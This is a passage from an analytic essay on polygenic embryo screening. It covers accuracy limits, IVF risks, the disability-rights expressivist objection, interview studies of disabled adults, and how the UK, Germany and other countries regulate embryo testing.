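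The non-identity problem doesn't undermine a child's complaints about being pressured or being told their scores, because the same child could have grown up without either. These complaints give parents reason to use the results with restraint. They would rule out selection itself only if most parents couldn't show that restraint, and nobody yet knows whether they can.

### What follows at present accuracy

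In his essay *The moral case for eugenics*, Savulescu argues that we have a moral obligation to pursue polygenic selection because of its potential for good. Yet he, Polyakov and others concluded in their 2022 paper that clinics should not offer the technology outside research. The two positions are compatible because, under the principle, parents should act on relevant information, so it has little force if that information is poor.

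Polyakov and colleagues assessed polygenic embryo screening as they would any other screening test, asking whether laboratories read the DNA correctly, whether the score predicts disease, whether using it improves health, and whether its wider effects are acceptable. They thought the DNA reading might be adequate after more research. They judged the screening worse on the other three questions, mainly because outcomes take decades to appear and the scores rely on dated data. They also objected that companies misled parents by advertising relative risk reductions, which made a free choice hardly possible.

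Scores for several diseases have improved since then, and most of them remain predictive among siblings, but most specialists are still not persuaded. Wang and colleagues (2026) would consider screening at most as a limited addition for patients already having established genetic tests. In the interview study, many patients were interested in screening, some only if it was free or affordable. Most doctors would not offer or discuss it, or would do so only in certain circumstances, such as when a patient asked.

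But a couple who already have biopsied embryos must choose one. Polyakov and colleagues accept that screening adds no physical risk for them. If two embryos look equally likely to implant, the couple's alternative to a weak prediction is to choose without one, so even a small expected benefit is a reason to prefer one embryo. This argument is more persuasive when the starting risk is high. A critical opinion article in Live Science (2026) accepts that it's hard to object to screening when prospective parents themselves have Crohn's disease or schizophrenia.

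Angus Clarke, a British genetics specialist writing for the Progress Educational Trust, rejects even this limited use. Clarke can't see how anyone who understands polygenic inheritance could offer it in good faith, partly because parents may unknowingly select for other traits. For example, Ishii cites research that links higher IQ to a greater risk of Parkinson's disease. But choosing an embryo by appearance or at random can also bring unknown traits, so unknown side effects would outweigh a small benefit only if there were some reason to expect them to be bad on balance. The known links to other traits are mildly helpful when parents select against most common diseases, but some are harmful when parents select for intelligence or education.

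The expected benefit also has to be worth the money. At Orchid's price of $2,500 per embryo, screening five embryos costs $12,500, which is most of the price of another IVF cycle. Saving the money could easily be the better choice for a couple who may need a second cycle to have a child.

### Extra cycles, unused embryos and regret

The case is much weaker for people who could conceive without IVF. Cohn and colleagues report that about a third of Americans in one survey said they would consider IVF just to use polygenic screening. Polyakov and colleagues think doing so would probably lower the overall chance of a healthy life, because IVF children have slightly higher rates of preterm birth, birth defects and some other conditions. They put the added risk at around 1%.

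Choosing by score among five embryos, each with a 50% chance of birth, lowers the risk of schizophrenia by about 0.3 percentage points and the risk of type 2 diabetes by nearly 6, according to the earlier calculation. A 1% risk of harm from IVF would outweigh the first benefit but not clearly the second, although a birth defect can be far worse than diabetes at sixty. The size of the risk is also disputed. Ishii cites studies suggesting that IVF children have good long-term health overall, and a meta-analysis in which biopsy did not worsen outcomes for newborns. Polyakov and colleagues' prediction is therefore plausible for some diseases but unproven in general.

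They also say that such a child could, in one sense, be harmed. The non-identity problem complicates this. If the couple had conceived naturally, they would have had a different child, so the ordinary risks of IVF don't leave this one worse off. A biopsy might leave the child worse off, because the clinic could have transferred the same embryo without one. The problem doesn't apply to the mother, who may have pain, bleeding, infection or a dangerous overreaction of the ovaries for the sake of a modest benefit to a child who doesn't exist yet.

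Infertile patients may also feel pressure to have extra cycles to produce more embryos to rank. Another cycle always brings some chance of a better embryo, so the principle favors more cycles until other reasons outweigh it. Those reasons should soon outweigh it, because with the best current diabetes score, going from five potential births to ten would lower the calculated risk only from 10.4% to about 8.2%.

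Patients may also discard embryos that could have become healthy children. The couple in the first published clinical case transferred none of their five embryos. All five had a raised risk of breast cancer according to Polyakov and colleagues, but not according to Lencz and colleagues. Either way, procreative beneficence gave the couple no reason to reject them all, because it only ranks the children they could have. The 2026 paper *Reclaiming ‘abnormal’ embryos after preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy* makes the same point about patients who want to transfer embryos that failed a chromosome test. The principle can't require parents to choose a better embryo when none is available, and clinics shouldn't use it to refuse a transfer in that case.

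Parents may find the choice distressing. Cohn and colleagues describe Belgian patients who wanted professionals to choose for them, to spare them difficult decisions. Clarke notes that a couple can never learn whether they chose well, because a child who develops a disease despite a low score doesn't prove the score wrong. Polyakov and colleagues fear that some parents will always believe they chose the "wrong" embryo. If their child falls ill, that regret will be hard to separate from wishing they had had a different child, since choosing another embryo could not have given this child better odds.

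## The objection that selection demeans disabled people

Embryo selection may also matter to people outside the family. A woman with schizophrenia who hears that clinics rank embryos by their risk of it may conclude that society would rather have nobody like her. Philosophers call this the expressivist objection, and Magnusson divides it into two claims. The first is that selecting against disability, or offering tests for that purpose, expresses a negative judgment about disabled people, such as that their lives are worth less. The second is that expressing this judgment wrongs them. The objection needs both claims, because there is no insult if selection expresses no such judgment, and disabled people may dislike the judgment without having a moral claim against those who express it.

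The objection was originally about prenatal tests that lead to abortion. Its best-known statement is *Disability Rights Critique of Prenatal Genetic Testing* (1999), which Erik Parens and Adrienne Asch wrote after a two-year project at The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute. Asch, a social psychologist who became blind as an infant, supported abortion rights but objected to the reasoning behind many abortions for disability. She thought parents who judge a whole person by one trait repeat a common form of discrimination, as when an employer notices an applicant's wheelchair and loses interest in their record. *Is selecting better than modifying?* quotes the report's complaint that prenatal tests suggest "there's no need to find out about the rest". *Hostile environments?* (Burke, 2021) quotes the philosopher Susan Wendell's blunter view that widespread selective abortion sends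 disabled people the message "we do not want any more like you".

Embryo selection fits this description less well. A woman who ends a wanted pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome was ready to have the child until she learned one fact about it. An IVF patient with five embryos hasn't yet accepted any of them, and she will probably leave some frozen whichever she chooses. Passing over an embryo is therefore a weaker sign of what she thinks about people with its condition, though she may still have rejected it because of a single trait.

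### What parents' choices express

In 1996 the philosopher Allen Buchanan proposed a test for what a decision expresses. By this test, choosing against a disability expresses a low opinion of disabled people only if nobody could be motivated to make the choice, or make it rationally, without holding that opinion. Parents clearly can make the choice for other reasons. They may fear the strain on their marriage, want a child who resembles them, or hope to spare a child hardship. Magnusson adds a couple who expect a disabled child to bring them joy but don't want to give up their social life, which may be selfish but implies nothing about disabled people in general. The philosopher Bonnie Steinbock concludes that wanting to avoid the birth of a disabled child does not mean valuing existing disabled people less.

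Magnusson finds this reply incomplete. A man who misses his uncle's birthday party might have been held up at work, but if he stayed away because he can't stand his uncle, the innocent explanations are irrelevant. Likewise, the judgment about parents must rest on their actual motives, which only research could establish.

Houtz and Mueller cite a 2021 survey of 714 American physicians in which 82.4% said that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people. In another study, parents of children with Down syndrome recalled that 61% of the specialists who gave them a prenatal diagnosis had presented it as bad news. Parents who rely on advice from such doctors may have kind motives but false beliefs. Families with disabled children fare about as well on average as other families, so a couple who expect disaster may be misinformed. But people can overestimate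 how hard a life will be without thinking less of the person who lives it. Asch treated misinformation as a separate problem that better counseling could correct.

People also don't fully control what their acts express, as the bioethicist Søren Holm points out. Someone may burn a flag as an artistic comment on nationalism, but onlookers have good reason to see hostility toward the country. Magnusson argues that disabled people can reasonably see hostility in selection too, given the long history of prejudice against them, whatever the parents intended. Critics might answer that flag burning has a conventional meaning that choosing an embryo lacks. The comparison is also weak because a flag burner wants an audience. A couple's choice among frozen embryos is usually known only to them and the clinic, and few disabled people will ever be able to infer anything from it.

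### Programs and their justifications

Magnusson thinks the objection is much stronger against institutions than against parents, because screening programs are public and their funding has to be justified. A couple may have many possible motives, but in his view a society that spends heavily on detecting disabilities before birth expresses a clear preference for nondisabled lives.

The official justifications give him some support. Burke, whose own child is disabled, describes research in health economics that compares the cost of detecting Down syndrome and ending the pregnancy with the cost of a child's first five years. She also repeats a French public health expert's explanation of how France came to screen for the condition. According to the expert, politicians wanted fewer affected births to save on care but could not admit it.

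Magnusson goes too far in calling the preference unambiguous, because institutions can have mixed motives too. A health service may offer a test because pregnant women ask for it, or so that parents can prepare for a disabled child. How the service measures success is a better guide to its motives. If it measures whether women understood the test and made the choice they wanted, a high number of births of children with Down syndrome doesn't count as failure. If it counts births avoided and money saved, it is stating explicitly in its own accounts that it would be better off with fewer disabled people.

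### Devaluing a condition or the people who have it

Buchanan accepts that people who favor testing want a future with less disability, but he denies that this devalues disabled people. On his view, we devalue disabilities because we value the welfare and opportunities of the people who have them. Nobody thinks that cancer research insults cancer patients. Munday and Savulescu make the same point with folic acid in *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* (2021). Doctors urge pregnant women to take folic acid to prevent defects of the spine and brain, and taking it shows no disrespect to people born with those defects.

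Selection, however, changes which child is born, whereas folic acid helps a particular child to be born healthy. Gyngell, Stark and Savulescu (2019), in *Drugs, genes and screens*, explain that this matters to critics because choosing between embryos involves preferring one possible person to another, while treating a person involves no view about whether that person should exist. They note that editing the gene in a single embryo would be closer to treatment, so the objection would apply less to it, although most people find editing more alarming than selection.

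Munday and Savulescu concede that selection can't separate the disability from the embryo. They answer that the rejected embryo never becomes a person who could complain, and that how we treat embryos is independent of how we treat people. Their answer shows that the rejected embryo has no grievance, but the objection was about people already alive. A better answer is that preferring one possible child doesn't imply that another would have mattered less. If a 16-year-old decides to wait ten years to have children because she thinks they will have a better start, nobody takes her to mean that the children of teenage mothers are worth less.

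The distinction between a condition and the person who has it is harder to maintain when people consider the condition part of who they are. Many Deaf people (the capital letter marks a cultural identity) see deafness as membership in a community with its own language, so they take a low opinion of deafness as a low opinion of themselves. Some of them oppose cochlear implants as well as genetic screening. Buchanan and his coauthors reply that such cases are exceptional, since there is no comparable culture of paraplegia or Tay-Sachs disease. Even where such a culture exists, it isn't clear that outsiders have to value the trait for their own children, just as parents who raise a child in their own religion don't insult other religions by doing so.

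This part of the objection hardly applies to diseases that kill in infancy. Gyngell and colleagues discuss the most severe form of spinal muscular atrophy (SMA), which killed untreated children so early that no adults had it who could feel demeaned. Adults with milder forms might, but wanting to avoid a child's early death implies nothing about them. That argument is weaker than it was in 2019, because new drugs and gene therapy now let some of these children grow up.

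### Whether the judgment wrongs anyone

The philosopher Timothy Murphy argued in 2011 that even if selection expresses a low opinion of disabled people, it does them no harm that would justify restricting parents. In his view, disabled people can form relationships, get an education, travel and practice a religion just as before, however many couples use the tests.

Magnusson replies that people can wrong someone without doing material harm, and that an act can be wrong even if the law should permit it. Someone who mocks a colleague behind her back has wronged her even if she never finds out and her career doesn't suffer. But the example shows only that such a wrong is possible, so Magnusson considers three accounts of what the wrong in selection might be.

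Asch's complaint about stereotyping suggests that if judging a student by her appearance is wrong, judging a possible child by one gene may be wrong in the same way. But the student exists and loses something, whereas the possible child never exists. The test also doesn't deny living disabled people a job or a place at a university. Stereotyping may well be a fault in the parents, but it doesn't explain how they have wronged a disabled stranger.

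Another account appeals to offense. Some disabled people find screening deeply hurtful, and the philosopher Jamie Lindemann Nelson thinks it odd for outsiders to debate whether they are right to feel that way. *Ethics in genetic counselling* cites research suggesting that prenatal screening adds to the sadness of people with Down syndrome who already feel devalued, but denies that this gives them a veto over policy. Hurt feelings are a good reason for clinics to write their leaflets tactfully, but they can't by themselves show that screening is wrong, since interracial marriage also deeply offends some people. Magnusson adds that the offense account understates the complaint, because activists who regard screening as a new form of eugenics are objecting to something worse than being upset.

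Magnusson prefers an account based on equal status. Relational egalitarians hold that equality is mainly about how people stand toward one another, and only partly about how much each person has. A state must therefore treat all citizens with equal concern and respect, and they must be able to see that it does. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholar Richard Pildes apply this idea to what laws express. Racially segregated public washrooms would have been an insult even if those for Black citizens had been as good and as numerous, and even if the legislators had felt no malice and merely wanted white votes.

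This account has the advantage of explaining how a public program can wrong people without taking anything from them and without anyone intending it, and it doesn't depend on how many people feel hurt. Magnusson adds that harm will probably follow anyway, because people whose government treats them as inferior may lose the self-respect they need to pursue other goals. But segregated washrooms had no purpose except to keep people apart, while a screening program gives parents information that many of them want. So whether the program demeans anyone must depend on whether its purpose is good enough.

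### The case of achondroplasia

Magnusson tests the account on achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism caused by a variant in a single gene. He imagines that a government responds to public demand by adding a reliable test for the condition to basic pregnancy care, so that parents can avoid having a child with dwarfism, and that people with dwarfism object.

Magnusson thinks they are right. Most of the disadvantages of dwarfism come from stigma and lack of accommodation, and many people with dwarfism are proud of it. Little People of America, their main US organization, describes dwarfism as a form of diversity and says that people don't need the new treatments to live "engaging, healthy, and productive lives". The government therefore can't plausibly claim to be protecting anyone's welfare. The remaining justifications are that lives with dwarfism are worth less or that society would be better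 without them, and no government may express either view about its citizens. He concludes that the government should withdraw the test and spend the money on accommodation.

The argument rules out welfare too quickly. Achondroplasia narrows the spinal canal and can cause sleep apnea and frequent ear infections. According to Houtz and Mueller, Little People of America opposes treatments aimed only at faster growth but favors research into reducing spinal problems and operations. It evidently regards those problems as bad in themselves and not as products of prejudice. A government could give the same reason for offering the test. That reason is not a pretext for contempt, though it may be too weak to justify the program.

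People with dwarfism may also want the test themselves. When both parents have achondroplasia, each pregnancy has a one-in-four risk that the child will inherit the variant from both of them, and such a child usually dies soon after birth. A government that withdrew the test altogether would take it away from these couples too. It could instead offer the test only for the fatal form, which would fit Magnusson's reasoning, since he objects to the purpose of a program and not to the laboratory method.

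Tay-Sachs and similar diseases are at the other end of his spectrum. They cause severe suffering in any society, and he thinks parents' strong interest in avoiding it can outweigh the complaint about status. For the many conditions in between, somebody has to decide which are bad enough. *An autonomy-based approach to assisted suicide* explains the problem this creates for any public list when it discusses prenatal testing. If a state permits tests only for "severe" conditions, it implies that those conditions, unlike others, justify ending a pregnancy. Removing dwarfism from the list would spare people with dwarfism that judgment but make it more pointed for people whose conditions remain.

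Asch wanted to avoid such lists. Magnusson quotes her as hoping to change how professionals talk about disability and what they tell parents, without limiting the tests that parents can have. That position is easier to defend than a ban because it corrects the misinformation and leaves the decision with parents, whose motives may be decent.

### What disabled people say

Many arguments on both sides assume that disabled people share a view of screening. Boardman and Hale (2018), in *How do genetically disabled adults view selective reproduction?*, interviewed adults in Britain with one of five kinds of genetic condition and found that they disagreed sharply. The interviewees were asked whether they supported screening the population for carriers of their own condition, before or during pregnancy. The table follows the study's participant lists, which contain 45 people, although the abstract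 gives the number as 43.

| Condition | People interviewed | In favor of screening |
|---|---|---|
| Thalassemia (a blood disorder) | 8 | 8 |
| Spinal muscular atrophy | 15 | 4 |
| Cystic fibrosis | 10 | 3 |
| Hemophilia and related disorders | 10 | 1 |
| Fragile X conditions | 2 | 1 |

The other 28 opposed screening or had mixed feelings. Seth, a doctor with cystic fibrosis (the names are pseudonyms), made the expressivist objection almost word for word. He said aborting a child because of a genetic disease implies "that one life is more worthy than another", and he felt he would be a hypocrite to accept it for Down syndrome when others could apply it to him. Jonathan, an accountant with SMA, attributed 97% of his daily problems to other people's attitudes. He and seven others would rather the money went toward removing barriers.

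Supporters of screening spoke with equal authority about their own lives. Chiara, who has thalassemia and needs regular transfusions, said "your freedom is always on a leash" and called parents who decline screening selfish. Three of the eight people with thalassemia thought preventing births of people with the condition should be compulsory. Stigma led people to different views, and those who favored screening mentioned stigma more often than those who didn't. Fariha, a British Bangladeshi woman, described how her condition lowered her whole family's marriage prospects.

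Boardman and Hale conclude that the best guide to someone's view of screening was whether they saw the condition as part of themselves. This may explain why none of the eight people with type II SMA, which begins in early childhood and then stays fairly stable, supported screening, while four of the seven with later-onset types did. Someone who remembers walking is more likely to see the disease as separate from themselves. Most conditions in a polygenic report also begin in adulthood, so people who have them may be less inclined to feel that selection targets who they are. But the researchers didn't interview anyone with heart disease or schizophrenia, and people with schizophrenia have faced much more contempt than people with heart disease.

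Much of the opposition was also opposition to abortion. Henry, who has cystic fibrosis, thought eradicating the disease would be "fantastic", but not if it meant abortion. For *Attitudes toward population screening among people living with fragile X syndrome*, Boardman (2020) interviewed 19 people, most of them relatives of someone with the condition. The great majority wanted screening before conception and screening of newborns, but only five supported screening during pregnancy. In Boardman and Hale's study, a woman with thalassemia who had religious objections to abortion was on her third cycle of IVF with embryo testing. Some people who reject prenatal screening would therefore probably accept embryo selection, although Seth's reasoning would apply to both.

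Both studies are small, and Boardman and Hale found most of their participants through support groups, so neither can show what share of disabled people feel demeaned. They do show that disabled people don't all reject testing. That weakens the objection if it is based on offense. It matters less on Magnusson's account, because a citizen can have a complaint about unequal treatment even if others in the same position don't mind.

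### Whether fewer people would mean less support

A separate argument is that if fewer children are born with a condition, the people who have it may lose political influence, specialist doctors and the company of others like them. Governments and drug companies may also lose interest in treating it. This could happen even if every parent chose respectfully, so refuting the expressivist objection would not answer this argument. Boardman and Hale list these effects as possibilities but did not measure them.

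The broad historical record doesn't show a loss of support. Prenatal screening spread in the United States in the same decades that disabled people gained legal protection, including the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. The two can therefore coexist, but screening may still have done harm, since disabled people might have gained even more without it. Rarity doesn't necessarily prevent investment either. SMA affects only about one in 12,000 babies, yet besides the $2 million gene therapy, Gyngell and colleagues describe a drug for it that costs $750,000 in the first year.

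Cyprus is a more direct case. It has screened couples for thalassemia since the 1970s, and very few children are now born there with the disease. The state kept treating existing patients, and one argument for screening was that fewer new patients would leave enough blood and money for those already being treated. So prevention can protect support for people already living with a disease. But Burke objects to this kind of cost-saving argument, and Cyprus may not be typical, because it is a small country where many families knew a patient.

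Polygenic embryo screening would prevent far too few cases to have this effect soon. Suppose every American IVF baby, about 100,000 a year, came from the embryo with the lowest schizophrenia risk among five, each with a 50% chance of birth. By the earlier calculation, their risk would fall from 0.87% to 0.60%, which would prevent about 270 cases. Roughly 31,000 of all American babies born in a year will develop schizophrenia, so the total would fall by less than 1%.

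Blame of parents whose children have a disease could spread faster than the disease declines. People who come to think that the parents could have prevented it may be less willing to help the family. In the interviews, Aliya, who has thalassemia, called a pregnant mother of an affected child "totally irresponsible" for leaving the outcome to God. Blaming parents for a polygenic disease would make even less sense, since screening would have left most of the risk in place, but a company that advertises halving the risk may lead the public to think otherwise. Some of the literature reviewed by Cohn and colleagues warns of stigma against people born without screening, and notes that biological explanations of psychiatric illness have not reduced the exclusion of those who have it.

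### What a polygenic ranking expresses

Parents who use polygenic scores are usually choosing between embryos that would probably both stay free of the disease. If one has a 0.5% risk of schizophrenia and the other 1%, Wendell's phrase "any more like you" hardly describes the embryo they reject. Munday and Savulescu compare these parents to people who try to prevent asthma, and nobody thinks those people look down on asthmatics.

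Asch's complaint about a single trait also applies less well to a combined index, which may cover twenty diseases. A critic could reply that reducing a possible child to one number is little better. But that objection would be to treating children as products, and it would apply equally to an index that covered only cholesterol and gout.

Small differences in risk don't entirely remove the judgment. Parents still choose the embryo with the lower risk because they would rather not have a child with schizophrenia, and someone with schizophrenia may find that painful. But the preference is about an illness, and many people with the illness share it. Choosing an embryo because its risk is a few points lower is very poor evidence of contempt for them.

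A company chooses which conditions to list, and the list is public. Munday and Savulescu report that in 2020 Genomic Prediction's test for intellectual disability flagged embryos with a predicted IQ below 75, although the usual diagnostic cutoff is 70. The company therefore counted as a risk some IQs that would not usually be diagnosed as a disability. When a list includes idiopathic short stature, which is often harmless, it is fair to ask what the company thinks is wrong with being short. Prices are much weaker evidence of a company's views, since companies mostly charge per embryo or per batch, whatever conditions the customer cares about.

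An embryo test that covers many traits can be less insulting to disabled people than one that covers few. A panel made up only of disabilities singles them out, while one that also includes heart disease, eye color and baldness places them among the many things parents might care about. By this reasoning, Nucleus demeans disabled people less than a company that reports only disorders, even though its wider range of traits worries the public more. But Nucleus's slogan, "Have your best baby", appears on subway posters, where it reaches people who would never see a couple's private choice. A passenger with an inherited disability can reasonably ask whether it implies that she is inferior.

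Magnusson's account doesn't fully cover these companies, because the duty to show all citizens equal respect belongs to the state, and a private firm can be disrespectful without lowering anyone's civic standing. The account would apply if a public health service paid for polygenic screening and justified the expense by citing the cost of caring for people with schizophrenia. A health index could raise the same concern if a government adopted it, since people could easily mistake an official figure for how much each condition subtracts from a year of life for a rating of the people who have it.

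### Choosing a disabled child

Some deaf parents, such as Sharon Duchesneau and Candy McCullough, have tried to have a deaf child. By Buchanan's test, neither choosing deafness nor choosing against it demeans anyone. Deaf parents can want a child who shares their language without thinking less of hearing people, and hearing parents who want a hearing child deserve the same charitable interpretation.

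An account based on social status distinguishes a deaf couple's preference for a deaf child from a public program to prevent deaf births. Hearing people have never had to fight for schooling or jobs because they can hear, so the couple's preference does not affect their standing. Deaf people have had to fight for both, and a public program would add to that history. This difference in social position is a reason to be more careful with public programs than with private choices, whether parents select for or against deafness.

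A state can also express a judgment by forbidding a choice. British law, as Munday and Savulescu note, explicitly forbids parents to select an embryo for deafness. The ban is hard to defend as protection for the child, because the deaf child would owe its existence to the choice and would very probably have a life worth living. If the ban doesn't protect that child, its defenders have to say that it would be better to have a hearing child, and deaf citizens have more reason to resent that judgment when it comes from Parliament than when it comes from a couple in a clinic.

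## Law and professional rules in different countries

A British couple is allowed to test their embryos for Huntington's disease if it runs in the family, but their clinic is not allowed to rank the embryos by risk of diabetes. An American couple can have both done and also get a prediction of height. The difference depends mostly on who has the power to decide which conditions are worth avoiding.

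| Country | Who decides | What the condition must be | Polygenic embryo screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A public regulator | Serious, and a particular risk for these embryos | Unlawful, according to the regulator |
| Germany | An ethics committee, couple by couple | A serious hereditary disease that the child is at high risk of | Apparently not permitted |
| France | Doctors at an approved center | Especially grave, incurable and traced to a variant in the family | Ruled out in practice |
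| Japan | The obstetricians' professional society | A serious hereditary disease | Not an approved use |
| Australia | Clinicians, under national guidelines | A condition that would severely limit quality of life | No specific rule |
| United States | Parents and companies | No requirement | On open sale |

### The British list

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) regulates British fertility clinics under a 1990 act, amended in 2008. The HFEA (2026) lists, in a paper for its board, the only five purposes for which a clinic may test an embryo. A clinic may check for an abnormality that could stop the embryo from becoming a baby, or for one that could cause a serious condition. It may also find out the embryo's sex if a serious condition mainly affects one sex, look for a tissue match with a sick sibling, or settle doubts about whose egg or sperm it used. Testing for any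 other purpose is unlawful, even if it might help the child. According to *Minutes of the Authority meeting on 25 September 2025* (HFEA, 2025), the head of policy told the board that a child's best interests have no bearing on which tests are legal.

An embryo can be tested for a serious condition only if there is a "particular risk" that it has the abnormality, usually because a parent carries it. The HFEA must also be satisfied that a person with the abnormality would have a significant risk of a serious disability or illness. The embryos of a man with the Huntington's variant meet both requirements. A couple with no family history can't have the same test, although the disease would be just as bad for their child.

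An HFEA committee decides which conditions are serious enough to allow embryo testing. It meets monthly and considers evidence from the clinic, an independent reviewer and Genetic Alliance, a charity for people with genetic conditions. The list has grown from 438 conditions in January 2016 to more than 2,000. According to the minutes in *Authority meeting* (HFEA, 2026), annual applications for embryo testing rose from 45 to 84 in the latest year.

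The committee also considers whether doctors can treat a condition, so a condition could be removed from the list as medicine improves. Few private health indexes adjust for better treatment in this way. The HFEA promised in 2013 to review the list every five years, but after its 2017 review it did not begin the current one until 2025.

British law also limits what parents may do with a test result. A clinic must not prefer an embryo known to have a serious abnormality over one not known to have it. Deafness comes under this general rule, but the rule doesn't prevent a couple from using an affected embryo if they have no other. Clinics must not help parents choose a child's sex for social reasons.

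Once a particular risk of one condition has justified a test, the law lets the HFEA permit the clinic to look for "any other" serious abnormality on the list, even if the couple has no particular risk of it. This made little difference when laboratories tested for one disease at a time, but sequencing can now check for hundreds at once. In May 2026 HFEA staff asked the board to choose between forbidding such extra results and allowing some of them. Allowing them would give a couple with a family history of Huntington's disease access to tests that other couples can't have. Staff also thought no patient could give informed consent to 2,000 tests, since a counselor would have to explain each condition.

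Ranking embryos by image is much less restricted than genetic testing. Under the HFEA's standard license conditions, clinics may use noninvasive methods to select embryos for viability, but they need authorization to look for a particular genetic or chromosomal abnormality. A network trained to predict pregnancy is therefore permitted, even though such scores can also weakly predict chromosomal abnormalities. The HFEA (2025) put the regulation of AI in fertility treatment on its board's agenda for November 2025.

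### Why the HFEA considers polygenic screening unlawful

In February 2026, the HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, made its case to the public in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence*. He writes that polygenic screening fits none of the five purposes. Couples who want it usually have no particular risk of the diseases it covers, and in his view the scores don't reveal a significant risk of a serious condition. According to the HFEA's board paper, a polygenic score also doesn't identify any particular gene, chromosome or mitochondrial abnormality.

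The point about abnormalities is the strongest. Almost everybody has some of the common variants in a polygenic score, so it would be odd to call any one of them an abnormality. The argument about risk is weaker. Under the liability model, if a type 2 diabetes score has an r² of 0.21, an embryo that scores higher than about 98% of people has a lifetime risk of roughly 53%. That is surely significant, though the committee might not consider diabetes serious enough. Some couples also have a family history of a polygenic disease.

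Julia Chain, who chairs the HFEA, gave another reason for the ban on polygenic screening at a conference in late 2025. According to BioNews, the news service of the Progress Educational Trust, she said that the screening assesses how likely a condition is, not whether it is present. But clinics may already test for harmful BRCA1 variants, and about three in ten women with such a variant never develop breast cancer. The law treats the two tests differently because a BRCA1 variant is an identifiable abnormality in a gene. The law therefore allows some uncertain predictions and forbids others, depending on how many variants they are based on.

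Thompson says the board confirmed in September 2025 that polygenic screening is unlawful. The minutes of that meeting record a more general decision and don't mention polygenic screening by name. The board decided "by clear majority" that clinics may use additional genetic information if both that information and the original test meet one of the permitted purposes.

### Patients who send their embryos' data abroad

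Some patients have found a way around Britain's ban on selecting embryos by polygenic score. Many British clinics offer PGT-A, which requires no family history. Laboratories now often count the chromosomes by sequencing, and the resulting file contains enough information to calculate a polygenic score. Devlin (2025) reported in the Guardian article *IVF couples in Britain use legal loophole to get IQ predictions* that couples were demanding these files under data protection law and sending them abroad, where companies ranked the embryos by predicted health, height and IQ.

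Two of the patients were at Avenues, a London clinic whose founder, the embryologist Cristina Hickman, alerted the HFEA and the press. According to a defense of legalization written from inside the clinic, also in BioNews, staff remained responsible for the patients' care but could not explain the scores or offer counseling about them. British clinics routinely ask patients on a consent form which embryo they want thawed, without requiring a reason. Hickman could not imagine a judge ordering a woman to accept embryo number three when she had asked for number one.

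In the HFEA's answer, Thompson writes that patients have no automatic right to the full genetic data, because data that can't lawfully guide treatment in Britain is not the patient's personal data. He also warns that a clinician who follows a preference based on polygenic results acts unlawfully and will face regulatory action, wherever the analysis took place.

A reply in BioNews disputes the first part. Article 15 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation lets people obtain the personal data an organization holds about them, and the regulation gives genetic data special protection. Neither the courts nor the Information Commissioner, who enforces the regulation, has settled whether an embryo's genome is the patient's personal data. The reply adds that a limit on how clinics may use information doesn't obviously cancel a patient's right to see it.

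The critics seem to have the better argument. Data protection law defines personal data as information relating to an identifiable living person, and the definition doesn't depend on whether a doctor could act on the information. An embryo isn't a legal person, but its chromosomes are copied in long stretches from its parents', so the file reveals a great deal about both of them. The HFEA might do better to argue that one parent's request would also expose the other's DNA, but that argument fails if both parents ask for the file.

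For the second part of his answer, Thompson relies on license condition T88, which forbids a clinic to transfer an embryo if the embryo, or material taken from it, has undergone an unauthorized test that supplies genetic information. Read literally, T88 might bar the transfer of every embryo a couple had scored, including one the clinic would have chosen anyway. It might also not apply at all, since an American company that receives a file never handles the embryo or its cells. Thompson treats the condition as a ban on choosing embryos by the results, rather than taking either reading to its extreme.

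A ban on choosing an embryo for a particular reason is hard to enforce when patients don't have to give their reasons. Couples can write an embryo's number on the form without mentioning its scores. If they tell their doctor about the scores, they may lose both their choice of embryo and the chance to discuss it. The HFEA is considering whether clinics' contracts with testing laboratories should limit the release of data. Compliance with those limits would be easier to check than a patient's motives.

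### The 2026 debate on reform

The HFEA has been asking for a new law since 2023. Its briefing for peers, *House of Lords debate* (2026), requests a duty to protect patients, authority over online fertility services and the power to fine clinics, but doesn't mention embryo testing. Fines would still make the ban easier to enforce. The HFEA can already suspend or remove a clinic's license, but this is a heavy penalty for thawing an embryo in breach of the ban, since it may disrupt treatment for all the clinic's patients. In May 2026 the government left the HFEA's proposals out of its legislative program.

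The article from Avenues proposes legalizing polygenic screening only for health, with compulsory counseling and no selection for intelligence or appearance. It compares this with earlier changes to British fertility law, including the 2015 legalization of mitochondrial donation, which uses part of another woman's egg to prevent a serious inherited disease. Mitochondrial donation is a useful precedent, but for a stricter system than the clinic wants, because the HFEA must approve each use and allows it only to avoid mitochondrial disease.

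Thompson says any wider testing is for Parliament to consider, as a joint committee did before the 2008 amendments. His critics agree about Parliament's role but think the current ban serves patients badly. The argument continued in late November 2026, when Ilic (2026) asked in *Embryo testing* where to draw the line between information and selection.

### Committees in Germany and France

Germany has no national list of conditions for which embryos may be tested. Its Embryo Protection Act of 1990 left the legality of testing in doubt until 2010, when the Federal Court of Justice ruled in favor of a Berlin doctor who had tested embryos and reported himself to the authorities. The next year, parliament banned testing except when a couple's genes create a high risk of a serious hereditary disease, or when the embryo probably has damage that would lead to stillbirth or miscarriage.

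Each couple must apply to an ethics committee. Under the federal regulations, the committee has four medical experts, an ethicist, a lawyer, a representative of patients and a representative of disabled people's organizations. Approval requires a two-thirds majority. Disabled people therefore have a vote on what counts as serious, which they would not have if a company drew up the list. However, their one vote in eight can't block an application on its own.

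Judging couples individually allows for family circumstances, but it can make the outcome depend on the committee. In 2020 Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled for a woman whose partner had myotonic dystrophy, an inherited muscle disease, after a Bavarian committee had refused her application. The judges held that courts may review such refusals in full, and that when a disease is less severe than the clearest cases, the couple's own situation can count, such as one partner having the disease. The same variant could therefore justify testing for one couple but not another.

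*Reproductive carrier screening*, a November 2026 article by the German-speaking geneticists Rudnik-Schöneborn, Zerres and colleagues, criticizes the German system for restricting couples' choices. It points out that German health insurance pays for a blood test for Down syndrome in practically any pregnancy where the woman says she is worried. A couple needs a committee's permission to examine a days-old embryo, but not to test a fetus some weeks later, when avoiding the birth would mean an abortion. Supporters of the law might answer that the physical demands of pregnancy justify giving a woman more freedom, but that explains why she may decide during pregnancy better than it explains why she should have to wait until then.

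*Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* (Haining, Savulescu and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis that found that the German framework does not allow polygenic screening.

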